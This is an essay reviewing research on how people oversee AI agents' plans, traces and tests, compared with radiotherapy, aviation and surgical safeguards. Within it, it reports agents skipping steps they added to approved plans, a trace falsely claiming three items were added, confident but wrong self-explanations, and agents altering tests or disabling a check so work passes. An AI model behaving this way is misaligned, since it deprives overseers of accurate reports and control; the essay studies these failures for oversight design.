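Suppose a customer asks an agent to make two currency exchanges at a bank, first buying 10,000 euros with dollars and then selling 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent drafts a plan in which step 1 is to log in and step 2 is to make the exchanges, with the purchase as step 2.1 and the sale as step 2.2. Both substeps have the right currency and amount, and the customer approves the plan. But the agent turns each main step into a single command to the bank's software, so it logs in, buys the euros and stops before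 making the sale. Its trace lists a successful login and a successful purchase.

The sale never happens, although the plan includes it and every line of the trace is true. To catch the mistake, the customer would have to know beforehand that the agent issues only one command per main step, or compare the trace with the original request afterwards and notice that the sale is missing.

### Trust in sound and flawed plans

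*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 248 people on this task and five others, such as paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is very weak by today's standards, and its tools were simulated, so nobody's money was at risk. A tutorial explained the rule of one command per step.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. Two groups could edit each plan before the agent started, and two could not. In each pair, one group left the execution to the agent. The other saw each command before it ran and could approve it, ask for a change or replace it.

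Three of the six plans were flawed, including the bank plan. Another, for a credit card task, never looked up the card's full number, although only the last five digits were known. The third, for booking a TV repair, ended with a step that no available command could carry out.

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5 and counted an answer as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. On the sound plans, 75% to 97% of answers were calibrated, depending on the task and the group, compared with 3% to 27% on the flawed plans. The overall average was 50%, the same score a participant would get by trusting all six original plans.

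The two groups that could not edit give the cleanest comparison, because everyone in them judged the same plans. On average, they distrusted flawed and sound plans equally often, 13% of the time, so their answers did not separate the two ($d' = 0$ in signal detection theory). However, the flawed and sound plans were for different tasks, and the flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered risky. One might have expected the risk to make people more careful.

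The measure has a weakness. Participants judged whether a plan would lead to a correct outcome, but the researchers scored them against the plan's rating, and a good rating did not always mean a good outcome:

| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted it (groups that could not edit) | Success when the agent worked alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79–89% | 78% |
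| TV repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 44% |
| Alarm | Sound | 94–97% | 95% |
| Flights | Sound | 84–87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

People who trusted the credit card plan were usually right about the outcome, but the researchers counted them as wrong. The researchers counted people who trusted the trip plan as right, although the agent then nearly always chose an itinerary that did not match the request. The clearest failure is the currency exchange, where at least 80% of people trusted a plan that never worked.

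Even there, a human assistant given the same plan would have made both exchanges. The plan was wrong only for an agent that issues one command per step. Newer agents are rarely so rigid, so this exact mistake is less likely now, but a reviewer still can't tell from a plan's wording how the agent will interpret it. He and colleagues suggest showing the command the agent would issue beside each step, so that people can see the effect of an edit before they approve it.

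### What happened when people could edit

Editing made the plans slightly worse on average. The original plans had a mean rating of 3.8, compared with 3.6 and 3.7 for the plans from the two groups that could edit. The currency plan improved, from 2.0 to about 2.4, but the three sound plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The TV repair plan also got slightly worse, and the credit card plan hardly changed.

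The currency plan needed only one correction, splitting a step in two, and the interface had a button for that. But only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan ended up with both exchanges made. On the alarm task, where the original plan was right, success was lower in the groups that could edit (75% and 82%) than in those that could not (95% and 89%).

Participants deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split them 126 times. Some found the plans far too detailed, and may have deleted details that looked redundant to a person but that the agent needed. They may also have felt they ought to change something, since they had editing tools and could earn a small bonus for good plans. Either way, these edits are false alarms, and they can break a sound plan. That is more harmful than a physicist wrongly querying a sound treatment plan, which wastes a colleague's time.

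### A reasonable process with a wrong answer

Traces contain information that plans lack, such as which pages the agent opened and what it found there. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in the traces of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

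In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and supervised it. One task was to work out how much a family of four visiting the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three of those six users noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. Only two participants overall noticed that the agent had assumed the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price.

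A trace can also be false. When one participant ordered a pizza, the agent logged that it had added three items to the basket. The participant believed the log, but the browser showed only two items.

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays for the second study. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary explained the answer in a few sentences, with links to screenshots. A specification listed what the answer had to satisfy, with a tick for each requirement the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants then judged whether answers from completed tasks were correct:

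| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 |
| Cited summary | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 |

Each display came with different tasks, so the differences between displays may partly reflect how hard the errors were to find. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they most often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

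The trouble is that right and wrong answers often come from the same process. Looking up the ticket prices, multiplying by four and comparing the total with the price of the passes is a sensible way to answer the aquarium question, even if one of the prices is a guess. Suppose that 70% of an agent's answers are right, and that the process looks reasonable in 95% of the right cases and 85% of the wrong ones. After seeing a reasonable process, a reviewer should put the chance that the answer is right at

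$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.95}{0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.85} \approx 72\%,$$

which is hardly higher than before. The airline pilots who accepted a computed route after viewing it on the national map had a similar problem, because the risk was in one leg of a route that looked sensible overall.

A description of the process helps when the process itself is wrong. One participant saw from the sequence of decisions that the agent had skipped a required step, checking whether the people reviewing a hiking trail had children with them. Participants also struggled when a display separated the findings from the order of the work. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited summary.

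Evidence also gave some people false confidence. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Others believed they had checked everything after looking at only some of the screenshots.

### Faster and more confident

The third study tested a display that combined the specification with the full trace. Users could click on a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong.

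The researchers report their results as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Participants caught errors faster with the new display ($g = -0.65$). Accuracy hardly changed, at 77.1% compared with 72.9% ($g = 0.18$). When participants missed an error, they were more confident in their wrong judgement with the new display ($g = 0.85$).

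The published averages also imply how many errors participants caught with each display:

| | Standard display | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants therefore missed 11 of 24 errors with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

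With so few cases, the time saved when catching an error could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for $g$ (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero. Over all answers, the new display saved only about 12 seconds. The interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88). Participants could also search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

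The design of the new display is a plausible cause of the rise in confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand and deliberately followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick if the agent reported meeting it, even when it had not. One participant remarked that the tick made the system seem "100% confident".

Participants also tended to check the easy things, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it, and missed errors elsewhere. Every participant thought on at least one task that the agent had not searched thoroughly enough, but no display could fully show what the agent had failed to look for. A trace lists the sites the agent visited and leaves out better ones it never found.

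### Making people question the plan

If people accept plans because they look reasonable, asking them a question might make them check more carefully. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI plans for five writing tasks and the drafts the AI had produced from them. The researchers planted errors in three of the plans. The plan for analysing product reviews contained a wrong step, the plan for reorganising council meeting minutes lacked a necessary step, and the plan for summarising a news article included irrelevant steps.

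Before giving their final judgement, one group of participants had to choose a step of the plan and say what the AI must have assumed in proposing it. They could pick an assumption from a list or write their own. A second group had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered neither.

People who answered the question about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who answered the what-if question missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the one that answered no questions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for choosing the assumptions question over the what-if question than for asking either one. Answering both questions gave no clear benefit. Participants thought the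 what-if question was more helpful, so user preference would be a poor way to choose between them.

The study's simple averages also conflict with its regression. In the simple averages, the assumptions group judged the plans most accurately. In the regression, which adjusts for the task and for differences between people, that group's odds of an accurate judgement were only 0.45 times those of the group without questions. The regression also makes people look more accurate on the plans with errors, while the simple averages show them to be less accurate on those plans. Both reversals would occur if the regression had modelled inaccurate judgements by mistake. In that case it would support the assumptions question even over no question, but Ghosh and colleagues present the figures as accuracy, so the result remains uncertain.

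The what-if question may have done badly because imagining that a step fails shows a reviewer how much the step matters, but not whether it is right. The pilots who flew between two storms needed to question the assumption that the forecast was reliable. However, a language model wrote the suggested assumptions in this experiment, and reviewers have to supply any that it misses.

### A plan with its assumptions marked

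Waypoint, the planning tool that Felder and colleagues built for software developers, requires the agent to list its assumptions in the plan. For each one, the agent must say whether it found evidence in the code, relied on an outside source, intends to test the assumption later or is merely asserting it. The plan also lists what the agent could not inspect, the options it rejected, and the tests that each phase must pass. Developers can comment on any line, reject an assumption or add a test, and the agent then revises the plan.

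The design came from interviews with ten software practitioners, some of whom described plans that failed because of facts missing from the code. One agent proposed a connection that the company's network did not permit, and the restriction was recorded only deep in another team's documentation. Another practitioner said some constraints existed only "in someone's head". Marking assumptions can prompt a developer to remember such a fact, but it can't help if nobody reviewing the plan knows it.

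Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the built-in planning mode of Claude Code or Codex. Review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it, including the time the agent spent revising. The number of revision rounds was the same, at 21 in each condition, but the developers asked for different things:

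| Subject of the request | Waypoint | Built-in planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests or other evidence | 20 | 6 |
| What the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| How to implement it | 6 | 7 |
| How the plan is presented | 7 | 12 |
| How the agent runs the session | 2 | 8 |

With Waypoint, developers spent less effort on getting a readable plan and more on its content. They also felt more in control and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes (an average rating of 3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38).

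There is less evidence that they understood the plan better. Fifteen of the 16 said that Waypoint helped them understand what the agent would do, but a three-question quiz, answered from memory, showed no significant difference. With so few people and questions, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Still, as in the trace study, the new display clearly raised people's confidence but had no clear effect when their knowledge was tested directly.

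The experiment could not measure whether developers caught more mistakes, because the researchers did not plant any. Asking for more tests is a sensible way to review a plan, but nobody knows how many faults the developers overlooked with either tool. Agents later carried out all 32 approved plans, and every result passed the researchers' tests of the required features, as did all 16 versions that agents wrote without a plan. The tests were therefore too easy to show any benefit from planning, let alone from reviewing the plan.

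### From the approved plan to the finished work

Catching a mistake in a plan helps only if the agent follows the corrected version. Felder and colleagues traced 51 requests that developers had added to their plans and that could be checked in the finished work. The agents carried out 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with built-in planning. In six of the seven failures with built-in planning, the agent skipped tests, final checks or delivery in small stages. In one of these, a developer had asked the agent to compare the result with every requirement at the end, and the agent added this step to the plan but never did it.

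The difference may have little to do with how the developers reviewed the plans, because the comparison is between two whole ways of working. Unlike built-in planning, Waypoint instructs the agent to record evidence for each test before marking it complete. Developers also made different kinds of request in the two conditions. Waypoint plans cost more to execute, at an average of $4.15 each compared with $3.29.

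Even with Waypoint, the agent did not always follow the approved plan. One plan ruled out a particular way of setting the order of a list, and the agent used it anyway. With built-in planning, an agent finished the server side of a feature but left out the web and mobile changes that the developer had approved. The result still passed all the researchers' feature tests.

Such departures seem to be common. Felder and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues of 16,991 runs, in which programming agents often deviated from the plans they were given. Good plans improved the results, but poor plans led to worse results than having no plan, so an agent that abandons a bad plan may help the user. Agents can also carry out a sound plan badly. In the experiment on everyday tasks, about a third of the runs with a top-rated plan still failed. In roughly half of these failures, the agent chose the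 right command but got a detail wrong, and in most of the others it could not produce a valid command.

Many developers nevertheless treat the plan as a reliable description of the work. Dhanorkar and colleagues found this habit among the 17 developers they interviewed. One read only the plan, objected to anything that seemed wrong, and said of the agent's work, "I don't care what it does in between." Another had reorganised the whole project around detailed specifications to avoid examining every step the agent took. In the Waypoint interviews, one practitioner barely reviewed the finished code because the plan had already described it.

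A developer may skim the code because they have already read the plan, or skim the plan because they expect to read the code later. Either shortcut can be reasonable alone, but a developer who alternates between them has to remember which one they read carefully each time. In a team, the person who approves the plan and the person who approves the code may each rely on the other to check carefully.

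Watching the agent work could reveal a departure from the plan early, but the 17 developers rarely watched. Most never actively looked at the agent's reasoning, and those who did mostly glanced at it. They usually gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they lost little by waiting for the result. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and agents now work for much longer without help, so developers lose more by waiting, but watching is also more tedious.

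Developers who did look could not always trust what they read. One estimated that the agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about 10% of the time, and said they sounded confident either way. Others found that correcting an agent partway through often failed, so they stopped it and started again with new instructions. One developer, however, read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked.

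### Approving one action at a time

Some agents ask for permission before certain actions. Magentic-UI, for example, asks before it does anything irreversible. The user then judges a specific action instead of a description of it, which avoids the gap between the plan and the work. But frequent requests can turn approval into a reflex. One practitioner in the Waypoint interviews said they had learned from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" without discussing the plan.

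That is one person's account, and there is little direct measurement of how carefully people read such requests. The closest is the trip to Japan in He and colleagues' experiment. The plan was sound, but the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary when carrying it out. In two of the groups, participants saw this choice and had to approve, correct or replace it before the agent continued. This step raised the share of successful trips from 3–6% to 22–23%, but more than three quarters of the participants who could have stopped the error still ended up with a failed trip. Some of them may have corrected the itinerary and then run into another problem.

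A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. At the software company Atlassian, engineers approved 82% of the coding plans that an agent called HULA produced, according to a study that Felder and colleagues cite. Like the surgeons' edit rates, this figure doesn't measure how many of the bad plans reviewers caught.

However, a user's attention is likely to fade when harmful requests are rare. Suppose an agent makes 100 approval requests a day and one in 500 is harmful. A user who spends ten seconds reading each request will spend about 17 minutes a day and see a harmful one about every five days. A user who approves everything without reading will be right 99.8% of the time and will seldom see any sign that this is a bad habit. Asking only about the riskier actions would make each request more worth reading, but the agent or its designer would then have to decide which actions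 are risky, and probably would not have included the wrong itinerary or the guessed ticket price.

The form of the approval request also matters. Some Magentic-UI users wanted to propose an alternative to the agent's action, not just accept or reject it. In Waypoint, an assumption counts as accepted unless the developer rejects it, because the designers feared that people would click through a long series of mandatory confirmations. With this default, the record of an approved plan looks the same whether the developer checked an assumption or never read it.

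## Can a second calculation or a trial run do what reading the plan cannot?

A reviewer who can't find a fault by reading a plan can look for it in two ways that don't require spotting one wrong line among hundreds. The reviewer can recompute the result by a different method and compare the answers, or carry out the plan where failure does no harm, such as on a test object instead of a patient.

### Recalculating and measuring the dose

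Hospitals use both methods on radiotherapy plans. In a *recalculation*, a second program uses its own algorithm to calculate the dose from the planned beams, the scan and the contours. For a measurement, staff deliver the beams to a *phantom*, a test object with radiation detectors, and compare the readings with the dose the planning software predicts for that object.

The two never match exactly, so physicists often use gamma analysis, which tolerates small differences in dose and position. For a measured dose $D_m$ at position $r_m$, the software searches all predicted doses $D_c$ at positions $r_c$ for the closest match:

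$$\gamma = \min_c \sqrt{\frac{\lVert r_c - r_m \rVert^2}{\Delta r^2} + \frac{(D_c - D_m)^2}{\Delta D^2}}.$$

The tolerances might be $\Delta r = 3$ mm and $\Delta D = 3\%$. A point passes if $\gamma \le 1$, and a typical rule accepts the plan if at least 90% of points pass. An accepted plan could therefore have a badly wrong dose at one point in ten, and those points could all lie along the edge of the tumour.

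Judging these measurements requires a better measurement. An auditing centre in Houston mails hospitals identical models of a head and neck. Such an audit covers the whole process, including the scan, plan, positioning and delivery, according to *Credentialing for participation in clinical trials*. *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials* reports that 82% of 1,139 irradiations passed between 2001 and 2011, with the pass rate rising from about 69% to 91%. The audit allowed dose errors of up to 7%. With a limit of 5%, only 69% of the irradiations would have passed. In proton therapy, a newer technique, the pass rate has stayed between about 74% and 80% for a decade, according to *Trends and Challenges*.

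The hospitals' own measurements rarely predicted these failures. *Institutional Patient-specific IMRT QA Does Not Predict Unacceptable Plan Delivery* (2014) compares the measurements with the outcomes of 855 irradiations. The measurements caught between 2% and 18% of the failures, depending on how one interprets the hospitals' results. Sensitivity ranged from 3% to 54% across measurement methods, but no pass mark gave both good sensitivity and good specificity.

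A hospital can fail the audit by positioning the model badly, which its own check of the plan would not reveal. That probably explains only a minority of failures, because recalculation finds most of them without using the machine. In *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans* (2019), the auditors recalculated the hospitals' plans and found this 12 times as sensitive as the hospitals' measurements. A conference summary by Kry gives the sensitivities as 72% and 6%. According to an abstract published by the AAPM (2018), there were 18 failures and the hospitals' measurements flagged one of them, so recalculation must have flagged 13. With so few failures, the true sensitivity of recalculation could be anywhere from about 47% to 90%, but chance can't explain a gap of 13 to one. Neither method was good at detecting modest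 errors.

The auditors used their own models of each type of treatment machine, so an error in a hospital's model would show up as a disagreement. A hospital may not have an independent model to check against. In *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation* (Wegener, Abu Rashed and colleagues, 2023), the vendor built the second program's model from measurements that the hospital supplied. If a hospital supplies the same faulty measurements for both programs, the programs will agree on the wrong dose. For this reason, Wegener and colleagues recommend collecting separate data.

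They also tested both methods on 30 head and neck plans and 30 altered versions with errors in the dose calculation, such as the wrong beam energy or a scan with part of the body cut off:

| Check | Altered plans missed, of 30 | Original plans flagged, of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalculation, judged by dose to the targets | 4 | 9 |
| Recalculation, judged by gamma analysis | 16 | 1 |
| Phantom measurement, judged by gamma analysis | 7 | 9 |

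These figures somewhat overstate how well the checks work, because the researchers chose the pass marks that worked best on these same plans. The phantom measurement missed errors in the density of the patient's tissue, since a phantom has its own density. Recalculation judged by target dose caught all the density errors but missed some subtle errors in the beam model. A hospital that used both checks would miss at most four of the 30 errors but would also query nine to 18 of the 30 original plans.

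Hospitals can also check the dose during treatment. A panel behind the patient records the radiation that passes through, so the check covers the actual machine and the actual patient. *Using eclipse scripting to fully automate in-vivo image analysis* cites a study of reported incidents, which found that such panels could detect 6% of the incidents when used only before treatment, 74% when used at the first session, and 91% when used over all sessions. A check during treatment can find an error only after the patient has received some of the dose. The first session delivers about 3% of the total in a course of 30, where later sessions may be able to compensate for an error, but 20% in a course of five.

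### Code that passes its tests

A software test is also a trial run. It runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the answer the test's author expects.

Much of the evidence on whether passing tests shows that a fix is correct comes from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from public projects. An agent writes a fix without seeing the tests, and the benchmark then runs only the test files that developers changed along with the original human fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's full set of tests on passing fixes from three agents, and 7.8% of those fixes failed.

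The researchers then had a language model search for inputs on which the agent's fix and the human fix behaved differently, and it found such inputs for 29.6% of the agent's fixes. Since a difference isn't necessarily a fault, they inspected 77 of these fixes and judged 22 to be certainly wrong. They estimated that about 11% of all the fixes that passed were wrong.

One wrong fix was for a geometry program that rejected valid points because it mistakenly treated their coordinates as imaginary numbers. The agent turned off the check for imaginary coordinates in the situation where the error occurred. This removed the error, but the program would now accept points that really did have imaginary coordinates, and the benchmark's tests didn't include any.

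Maintainers reject far more than 11%. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written pull requests without telling them who wrote each one. Even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. The adjustment was needed because they also rejected 32% of human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

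The two figures differ mainly because Wang and colleagues counted only fixes that certainly behaved wrongly, while the maintainers could also object to code that was verbose or broke the project's conventions. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would. The newest model in the METR study dates from 2025, and today's agents are much better, so both percentages may now be lower.

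Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, about 30% of which OpenAI estimates are broken. Some tests fail correct solutions because they require details that the task never mentioned. Others, which engineers found in 9.4% of tasks, check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Both benchmarks drew their tests from real projects, so a maintainer's own tests may well have similar flaws.

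### When the plan and its check share a mistake

A check is of little use if it relies on a faulty premise taken from the plan. Suppose someone enters too small a margin for a prostate, as in the study by Court and colleagues. The recalculation program reads the resulting target from the plan and confirms that the target will receive its dose. The phantom contains no prostate, so its detectors can confirm only that the machine delivers the planned beams. The plan correctly passes both tests, but the patient is still underdosed.

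Passing such a check is no evidence about the margin at all. Suppose that 5% of plans contain a calculation error and 2% a wrong margin, independently. If recalculation catches 80% of the calculation errors and raises no false alarms, the share of passing plans that still have a calculation error is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.2}{1 - 0.05 \times 0.8} \approx 1\%.$$

The share of plans with a wrong margin is still 2%. Calculation errors were more than twice as common as wrong margins before the check but are only half as common among the plans that pass, so a reviewer should now spend more time on the margin.

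A check can catch the wrong margin only if it gets the right one from somewhere other than the plan. It could compare the number on the request form with the number in the clinic's directive. This would also avoid the false alarms that arose when a physicist redrew the margin in a second program.

The same thing happens when an agent writes both a program and its tests. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) describe an agent that had to calculate the stress in a metal that hardens as it deforms. The agent misinterpreted one of the metal's properties and used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected test results. The tests passed, but the program failed four of five independent checks.

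To see how this can happen, suppose a metal has a stiffness of 200,000 megapascals, starts to deform permanently at a stress of 250, and has a hardening value of 50,000. If this value means the rise in stress per unit of permanent strain, the rise per unit of total strain is

$$\frac{200{,}000 \times 50{,}000}{200{,}000 + 50{,}000} = 40{,}000.$$

Stretching the metal by a further 0.001 then raises the stress to 290. An agent that mistakes 50,000 for the rise per unit of total strain will calculate 300. If it makes the same mistake in its test, the test will compare 300 with 300 and pass.

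Hamdi and colleagues analysed 249 wrong programs that agents had submitted after checking their own work. In 28.5%, the tests shared an error or an unsupported assumption with the program. More often (73.1%), the agent had tested too few situations, such as trying a three-dimensional calculation only on a perfect cube. In 12.0%, it had changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program. Language models assigned these categories, and their labels often differed, so the percentages are approximate.

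*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much an agent's own code misleads it. The researchers collected faulty programs and had five language models write tests for them. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the disadvantage.

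The cause seems to be that the models expected the wrong answers. Both sets of tests ran at least 95% of the lines of code on average, so a reviewer could not have told them apart by the usual measure of coverage. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the faulty behaviour less, but they were more likely to flag it as faulty. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports a similar problem. Of the tests models wrote from faulty code, 3.84% confirmed the fault as correct behaviour and 2.98% caught it.

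Even the better figure of 25% is low, though the researchers deliberately chose faults that were hard to expose and used fairly small models. The result still shows that a check with an independent starting point can miss most of the faults it is meant to find.

Hamdi and colleagues also tried assigning the tests to a second agent, which could run the program but not read its code. With GPT-6 Astra writing the programs and Claude Fable 5.1 testing them, the estimated chance of three successes in three attempts was 88.8%. Working alone, the two models reached 68.8% and 79.4%, but they could not run any code in that setup, so the second agent may not explain all of the improvement. The pair still submitted six wrong programs in 85 attempts, and ten when the models swapped roles.

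The two agents worked from the same specification, so an error in it would have misled both. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) notes that writing a correct specification still needs a human, and that people easily mistake passing tests for proof.

### Rehearsing a release, a route or an operation

A check from one field is likely to work in another if it has its own source of truth, if a trial run resembles the real thing, and if someone has time to act on a failure. The methods differ greatly on these conditions:

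| Check | Source of truth | Difference from real execution | Time to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dose recalculation | Separate algorithm, same scan and contours | No machine | Before treatment |
| Phantom measurement | Detectors | No patient anatomy | Before treatment, but not with the patient on the table |
| Imaging at the first session | Radiation through the patient | None | Before later sessions |
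| Agent's own tests | Agent's reading of the task | Chosen inputs | Before merging |
| Staged release | Real use | Few users, short period | While the change is reversible |
| Route simulation | Often the planner's own forecast | Simulated weather | Minutes, if in flight |
| Surgical simulation | Usually the planner's own scan | No registration error or tissue movement | Before the operation |

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a small share of its users, watches for problems, and extends it to everyone if none appear. Like the first session of a long course of radiotherapy, this limits the harm without eliminating it. The chance of revealing a fault depends on how often the fault occurs and how many requests the trial includes. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, a trial with 20,000 requests has an 86% chance of triggering it at least once, and a trial with 2,000 has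 an 18% chance.

A trial run also helps only if someone notices the problem before the trial ends. If an agent's change leads to blank customer details on invoices, no one may complain until the invoices go out at the end of the month, long after a one-day trial. The company can still restore the old code then, but the faulty invoices will already have been sent.

Simulating a route takes little effort and does no harm, but it can easily repeat the planner's mistake. A simulation that used the same forecast as Layton and colleagues' planning program would have shown the aircraft passing safely between the two storms every time. A better simulation would vary how the storms move and grow. If the gap closed in six of 20 runs, the pilot would have a concrete reason to choose the western route. Someone would still have to decide how wrong the forecast might be, and too narrow a range would make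 the route between the storms look safer than it is.

Terrain is easier to check than weather because it doesn't change. At Cali, simulating the descent along the new course over a terrain map could have warned the crew about the mountains, if they had waited for the result before turning. A simulation would not have helped the Waymo car that asked about the school bus, because it would have relied on the remote worker's wrong answer and shown a clear path past the bus.

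Surgery is the hardest case, because nobody can rehearse on the patient's own anatomy. A surgeon can practise on a screen or on a printed model, but both come from the same scan as the plan. If a blood vessel is missing from the planner's map, a simulated drill that uses the map will pass through the vessel without triggering an alarm. A simulation on the scan also can't reveal a registration error, because the path and the anatomy share one set of coordinates.

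Surgeons can instead test the plan in small steps during the operation. Before driving a screw into the spine, for example, they can insert a thin wire along the path and take an X-ray. The X-ray shows where the wire actually is in the bone, independently of the navigation system, and the surgeon can still pull the wire out. This works less well for an electrode in the brain, where the first pass may already cause a haemorrhage.

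Early checks leave more time to act. Lack and colleagues built a program that scans radiotherapy records every night for errors such as a mistyped patient number. These errors can delay treatment by up to a week if staff find them late. The program detected 84 errors in 2016. The researchers estimate that this saved 795 hours, though they based the figure on the longest time each correction might have taken. After the clinic changed its working methods, the number of errors fell to 44 in 2017.

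### Does a passed check make reviewers less careful?

Automated checks could let reviewers spend their time on questions that need judgement. In *Development and evaluation of an automated report-based chart checking tool*, Semeniuk and Wroe (2026) make this case for a program that compares more than 50 details of a radiotherapy plan with the hospital's records in about ten seconds. People still judge whether the contours are good, whether the planner used the right scan, whether earlier treatment matters and whether the plan reflects the doctor's intent.

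There is good evidence that such a program finds errors people overlook. Of 463 plans about to go to a physicist, 48.6% contained at least one error. The program also found errors in 37.1% of a separate set of 159 plans that physicists had already checked and approved. Most were minor, such as scheduling two kinds of X-ray imaging when the doctor had prescribed one.

The fall from 48.6% to 37.1% is a poor measure of what the physicists caught, because the two sets contained different plans. The researchers also left the doctor's written directive out of the second comparison, although 6.3% of plans in the first set had errors in it. They say the physicists were effective at catching severe errors, such as a wrong dose or treatment site. They did not report how often the program raised false alarms.

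The objection is that a physicist who sees a page of green marks may look less carefully at everything else. Semeniuk and Wroe did not measure whether this happened, or whether physicists used the time they saved to examine contours and treatment histories. They do worry that trainees might come to rely on the program before learning to check plans themselves.

How much this matters depends on which errors are dangerous. Suppose 100 plans contain ten errors, six that software can check and four wrong premises that it can't. A physicist working alone who catches 60% of each kind misses four errors. If the physicist left the six to software that catches 95% of them, total misses would rise only if the physicist's catch rate for wrong premises fell from 60% to below 7.5%.

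But the calculation changes if most of the six are trivial. Suppose only one of them is serious, but all four wrong premises are. The physicist alone misses two serious errors. The physicist and the software together miss more than two if the physicist's catch rate for wrong premises is below 51%.

A fall of that size is plausible. In the Nottingham mammography study, readers' sensitivity fell by much more than that on cancers the software had failed to mark. This is only indirect evidence, because the mammography software was supposed to find those cancers, whereas a chart checker is not meant to check the items it leaves to people. Semeniuk and Wroe's program makes this clearer in some cases by listing items it has not verified. For instance, if a patient must hold their breath during treatment, it reminds the physicist to check the breathing recording.

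## Do checklists, early sign-off, hard limits and planted errors carry over from one setting to another?

Few safeguards have spread as widely as the checklist, but three others have a track record in at least one field. With early sign-off, someone approves the goal and premises of a plan before the plan exists. A hard limit is a restriction on actions that the machine enforces regardless of what plan a person has approved. Planted errors test whether reviewers catch mistakes. Radiotherapy researchers use them in studies, and they can also be used during ordinary work. Each safeguard works for particular reasons, which may not hold in another field.

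### The surgical safety checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for operations. The surgical team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. At each pause someone asks aloud about things such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and known allergies. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) compares 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths and complications both fell sharply. But the study had no comparison group, so any other improvement at those hospitals would also have looked like a benefit of the checklist.

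Ontario's hospitals all adopted checklists between 2008 and 2010, which allowed a much larger test. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after, covering more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reported a randomised trial at two hospitals in Norway. Five surgical specialties began using the checklist one after another, in random order, so the researchers could separate its effect from changes over time.

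| Study | Complications before | Complications after | Deaths before | Deaths after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight hospitals, 2009 | 11.0% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 3.86% | 3.82% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
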